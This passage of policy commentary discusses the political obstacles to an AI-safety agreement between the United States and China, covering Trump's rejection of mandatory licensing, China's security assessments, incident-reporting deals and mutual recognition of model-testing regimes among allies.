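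The main obstacle is political. Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, and he rejects international rules on principle. China already makes many public AI services pass a security assessment, so it could accept a duty to test models if its own institutes did the testing. It probably wouldn't accept foreign inspectors. For now, the United States and China could probably keep an agreement to report incidents, with a clear definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting, and could write test methods together. American allies could go further and recognise each other's hacking tests if Washington published its framework or at least showed it to them.
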